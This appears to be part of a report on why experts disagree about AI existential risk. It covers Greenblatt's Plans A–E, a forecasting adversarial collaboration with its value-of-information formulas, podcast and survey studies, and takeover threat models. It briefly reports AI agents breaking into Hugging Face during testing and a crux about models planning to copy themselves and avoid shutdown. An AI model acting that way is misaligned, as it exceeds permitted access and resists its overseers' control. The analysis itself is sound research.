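*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, describes what could be done at different levels of political will. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work while AI improves slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work. Plan C relies on the leading company to spend its lead of two to nine months on safety and then hand work over to AI quickly, perhaps with makeshift safeguards. In Plan D, a small team works with limited computing power inside a company that gives it little support. Plan E assumes even less political will.

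The table gives one statement for each position on each question. Greenblatt's row lists what his plans require, not what he predicts. A blank cell means the works discussed here don't clearly answer the question.

| Position | Will developers take enough care? | Will governments and the public respond in time? | Can rivals or states hold back together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | In 2019, expected researchers to fix the causes of faults | In 2020, expected institutions to have years to deal with AI | Has argued that competitors should all settle on being careful |
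| Christiano | In 2023, expected developers to choose less safety than the public should demand | In 2019, described a decline with perhaps no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong | In 2023, thought a global, enforced pause could reduce the risk a good deal further |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | In 2025, compared AI developers to alchemists | In 2022, Soares expected warning shots to change little | In 2025, called for an international ban on building superintelligence |
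| Narayanan and Kapoor | In 2025, argued that unsafe products can be bad for business | In 2025, expected slow adoption to give society time to adapt | In 2025, argued that limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce |
| Amodei | In 2026, said only a law could ensure that companies in general comply | | In 2026, proposed agreements between companies in democracies, and later between states |
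| Greenblatt | Plan C requires the leading company to spend its lead on safety | Plan B requires the US government to secure one to three years | Plan A requires strong international cooperation |

### Mixed cases

Hardly anyone in the table is simply optimistic or pessimistic about people. Shah, for example, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but wants outsiders to hold his own company accountable. These views are consistent because a low risk can still be higher than it should be.

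In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI would eventually take over, but a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Much of his concern is therefore about risks other than AI takeover. Someone who looked only at the 22% might miss this and call him an optimist.

Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely pessimistic about the technology, but their remedy requires more of governments than almost any other proposal. Past treaties give them limited support. Their position is still consistent, because if they are right about the technology, even a treaty with a small chance of success is better than letting the race continue. They also find some hope in the fact that people have avoided nuclear war so far.

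Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei doubts that companies will hold back unless they are forced to, but he doesn't want AI development to stop. His disagreement with them is therefore partly technical. If he became convinced that the next generation of AI would probably kill everyone however carefully companies built it, he would expect little benefit from a slower pace. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less reason to want a ban if they came to believe that an extra year or two of research could make such a system safe.

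Narayanan and Kapoor find slow institutions reassuring because they limit how much power people will give to AI before understanding it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* presents slow institutions as a danger. Which view is right depends largely on whether AI can do great harm before organisations adopt it.

The 2026 break-ins are awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so customers' slowness to adopt AI gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary precautions might well have prevented the break-in. The case weakens the idea that slow adoption is enough protection more than it weakens their broader view that people can control AI.

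Greenblatt's plans help sort out mixed cases because they separate what someone thinks should happen from what they expect. A researcher could want Plan A, expect Plan D, and prepare for Plan C because she thinks her work would make the most difference there. A colleague who agrees with her about every technical question might campaign for a treaty because he has more faith in governments. The choice greatly affects how much safety work is possible, since the ten years in Plan A are at least 13 times as long as the lead in Plan C.

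Sorting the plans by political will also overlooks differences between companies and governments. In 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed a flagship model although the president had refused to slow AI down. The delay was planned to last six weeks, less than the two-month minimum in Plan C's range. Conversely, a cautious government could face companies that do as little as the law allows. A single scale of political will would put these two cases close together, even though the first calls for work inside the company and the second for better inspectors.

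## What studies of the disagreement have found

People's published views show where they disagree but rarely what would change their minds. To find out, researchers have had people with opposing views argue for weeks, compared what experts say in interviews, and sent out questionnaires. Nobody designed these studies to separate beliefs about people from beliefs about technology, but the results contain some evidence about both.

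### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups had incentives to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that many of the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

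Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the study, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested many of them.

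Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, where they tried to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition covered extinction, or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy, in either case for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

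The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in the original estimate.

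These three changes are the study's most direct evidence that beliefs about human conduct can be cruxes. The crux was apparently large for the participant who halved an estimate of 60%. But all three participants' final estimates were still far above the highest among the sceptics, which was 2%. By the same reasoning, someone who was reassured by governments' interest in 2023 had a reason to become more worried when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025.

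Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted each group's own arguments into six kinds, and on each side one kind was largely about people. The concerned group argued that short-term incentives could make companies and other developers incautious. The sceptics thought people would probably solve the problems of alignment and control, and one complained that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails".

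The Forecasting Research Institute names four main sources of the disagreement:

- How long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI.
- How adequately society will respond to the danger.

Of the four sources of disagreement, only society's response mainly concerns people and institutions. Nobody measured how much each source contributed, so the share due to society's response is unknown.

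### How much a crux would tell someone

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Most people spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

An event can be a large crux for someone and still be unlikely to change their mind, because they don't expect it to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a measure called value of information (VOI), which combines the size of a possible change with its probability. Let U be a catastrophe and C the event that might change someone's mind. The calculation is:

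VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here P(U) is the person's present estimate, and D(q, p) measures how far an estimate has moved when it goes from p to q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The logarithms are base 10 and give changes among very small probabilities, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%, more weight than subtraction would. If the estimate doesn't change, D is zero.

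Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. Someone who expected their estimate to be lower on average after learning whether the event happened should lower it now.

The fall from 25% to 6.2% gives a D of about 0.0536, and the rise to 29.7% gives about 0.0025. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

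To interpret that number, we need to compare it with the value of the most informative answer possible, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, learning this would have a value of about 0.244, and the event in the example provides about 5% of that. The person still expects their estimate to move by about 7.5 percentage points (0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7), so the crux is well worth knowing about.

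The example represents a typical concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question provided a little under 10% of the maximum. Learning the answer to their own best question would therefore leave each person with most of their uncertainty.

### Whether a crux would bring two people together

Two people can both learn a great deal from an event without agreeing any more than before. For example, a new safety law might reassure an optimist and leave a pessimist as worried as ever. Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), to find out whether the answer to a question would narrow a disagreement:

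VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

The weight w is the chance of C, and it has to reflect both people's estimates if they disagree about it. The measure is positive if the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to disagree more. The gap, which also uses logarithms, reflects how much each person's forecasts would improve if they switched to the other's estimate and the other turned out to be right.

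In an ideal case, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, and they disagree only about whether AI will transform the economy by 2030. Alice gives this a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Both would put the risk at 90% if it happened and below 1% if it didn't. Learning whether it will happen would remove almost all their disagreement, and the question's value of discrimination is 99.3% of the maximum.

The study found nothing close to this. Its best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant to this question but don't settle it, because an evaluator would have to conclude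 that models could do all three things outside a test.

A low value was partly unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. A dangerous model, a failed international agreement and a serious accident might together change a sceptic's mind much more than any one of them would alone.

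### The questions about governments and companies

About ten of the 37 questions were mainly about what governments, investors or the public would do. The table gives the median answers to five of them, with the METR question for comparison. The last column shows each question's value of information for the concerned group, as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't | Share of maximum |
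|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.2% | 0.7% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% | 25.8% | 0.7% |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI development for six months or more | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
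| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.4% |

The medians in one row may come from different people, so they don't fit together like one person's estimates.

An enforced pause would cut the concerned group's median estimate by more than half, which makes it a large crux in the ordinary sense. It scores poorly on value of information because hardly anyone expected a pause. Most arguments about international agreements may have the same problem. People can agree that a treaty would help enormously and still learn little from asking whether there will be one, because they are nearly sure there won't.

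The concerned group also gave a much higher chance than the sceptics that the US government would require testing, 80% to 10%. People who expect disaster therefore don't always expect governments to do nothing. They may think AI will alarm governments into acting but be too dangerous for that action to be enough. On a more detailed question about AI regulation, however, the sceptics gave the higher chance, about 50% to 36%.

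Learning whether the US required testing would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. This surprised the researchers, but participants could have expected testing to help and still answered this way. They had to imagine a world in which the requirement existed, and governments are more likely to pass one if AI has become frightening. If testing reduced the risk by a fifth, but the risk before testing was a quarter higher in worlds where governments required it, the two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The study therefore doesn't measure how much participants thought a given policy would help.

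The same difficulty affects a question about warning shots, which described two events in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate if this happened was 37% when they answered quickly, but only 17% when they spent longer on the question. The group was small, so the difference may be chance. Or people may have first thought of the deaths as a sign of danger, and later of how strongly governments would react.

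The sceptics' median would rise to 1.3%, about 13 times their original estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that sceptics tended to think AI was unlikely to do great harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. A second, deadlier event would count against both beliefs, and sceptics would raise their estimate partly because people had failed to prevent a repetition.

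### Arguments from a podcast

An adversarial collaboration takes months and involves few people. Koçak and colleagues compared many more experts, without asking any of them to take part, by using language models to analyze Lex Fridman Podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. The models were used to find root disagreements, which are disagreements that don't depend on any other. They paired every optimistic conclusion about a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest. A pair didn't count as a disagreement if one person could hold both conclusions. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

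On existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs, and the two guests really disagreed in 82% of them. Of the root disagreements, 40.1% were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. The rest were about definitions.

Forecasts were only 10.7% of the premises guests used but more than a quarter of the root disagreements. Facts were 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Guests on both sides cited many facts but mostly disagreed about what would follow from them.

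The low figure for values in the existential risk debate is probably not just a failure to notice values that speakers left unstated. The models' analysis also covered unstated premises, and it found many more conflicts over values when guests discussed whether AI could replace human relationships. Values made up about 30% of the root disagreements in that debate.

These percentages don't measure how much of the disagreement is about institutions, because a belief about institutions can be of any type. For example, "Congress will require testing" is a forecast, "competition makes companies careless" is a causal claim, and "the company broke its promise" is a claim about a fact.

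### Counting the arguments about people

The study's supplementary catalogue groups the arguments about existential risk into 70 mechanisms, 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic, each a series of causal steps. Koçak and colleagues put nine of them under human misuse, power and governance. Of these, the most common optimistic mechanism is that AI is a tool and the real danger is people misusing it. The most common pessimistic one is that a few states or companies will use AI to control everyone else.

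Nine is too low, because claims about institutions also appear under other headings. Another 12 mechanisms include a clear step about what developers, governments or the public will do, for a total of 21 out of 70, or 30%. For example, some optimists argue that developers can add safeguards at each stage, or that society will have time to respond because the necessary data centres take years to build. Some pessimists argue that governance will fall behind the technology, or that complacency and denial will delay safety work. Someone who drew the line differently would get a somewhat different number.

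Some mechanisms are much more common than others. Weighted by how often guests on this podcast used them, the 21 about human conduct account for about 43% of the pessimistic arguments and 26% of the optimistic ones. The pessimists' most common single argument, however, was about an AI with the wrong goals.

Even the broader count may miss much. None of the 70 mechanisms covers developers giving up safety to win a race or whether states could verify a treaty. The researchers treated arms races, regulation and international coordination as separate topics. They could assign up to three topics to each conclusion, but the comparison on existential risk might still have left out a guest who argued that states will never agree to slow down.

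A common argument also isn't necessarily a source of disagreement. If optimists and pessimists both think governments are slow, that belief can appear in many arguments without explaining why the two groups reach different conclusions.

The method is hard to judge from outside. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, a clear improvement on an earlier version. The students checked how well the models had extracted the arguments, but not how well the models had sorted disagreements into types. One host also chose the guests, and that host's conversations tend towards science and technology. A podcast that mostly interviewed diplomats and regulators would probably produce a different catalogue.

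### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people but usually reveal less about their reasoning. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

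Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remained sceptical even after they had read about the arguments for weeks and could summarise them well.

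The disagreement between Field's two groups looks technical, but whether a tool stays under control also depends on who is using it. A system that any careful company could control might still be dangerous if a careless company had it.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Several of the scenarios that worried these researchers most involved people misusing AI. For example, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This shows that AI researchers care about human conduct, but not that their views about it explain why some expect extinction and others don't, since two researchers could be equally worried about dictators and still disagree about whether AI will escape human control.

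### Does worldview or social group come first?

All of this assumes that people's estimates depend on the reasons they give, but their estimates may instead shape which reasons they find convincing. Someone who feels that the world is fragile might readily believe in both dangerous AI and reckless companies, while someone who expects life to go on much as before might doubt both. Changing one of these beliefs would then have little effect on the person's estimate, because they would soon find another reason for it.

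Studies of other subjects make this plausible. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed Americans about climate change and found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more sharply divided according to their cultural values, but were not more worried.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as happened to many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

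When Koçak and colleagues compared the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two root disagreements they found was whether arguments about existential risk can be tested at all. Someone who thinks these arguments can't be tested is unlikely to be persuaded by a better version of one, whether it is about neural networks or competition between companies.

Social groups seemed to matter too. For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Shah, Christiano and Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. If they did, the group's median estimate would be 6%. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response, but would pay attention if superforecasters became more worried.

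Revising an estimate because your peers revised theirs can be reasonable, even though it looks like conformity. If three well-informed people whose judgement you trust halve their estimates, they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than a wish to agree with friends, though their study couldn't distinguish the two. The study also couldn't separate the effects of worldview from those of profession, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group came largely from one community.

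Some of the results are hard to explain by general pessimism or optimism. The concerned group expected more from the US government on testing than the sceptics did, and three of its members lowered their estimates when the political news improved. The two groups were also much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

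Their difference in worldview may therefore be mostly about how fast the world can change, which would affect both kinds of belief. People who expect AI to take centuries to overtake us have little reason to worry that legislatures are slow, but if they expected it within twenty years, they might think that even a good legislature would be too late.

We will know by the end of 2030 which group better predicted what governments would do. So far the sceptics look closer to the truth about compulsory testing, since Congress had passed no law requiring it by early December 2026. The experts in the 2022 tournament predicted technology better than the superforecasters did. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025.
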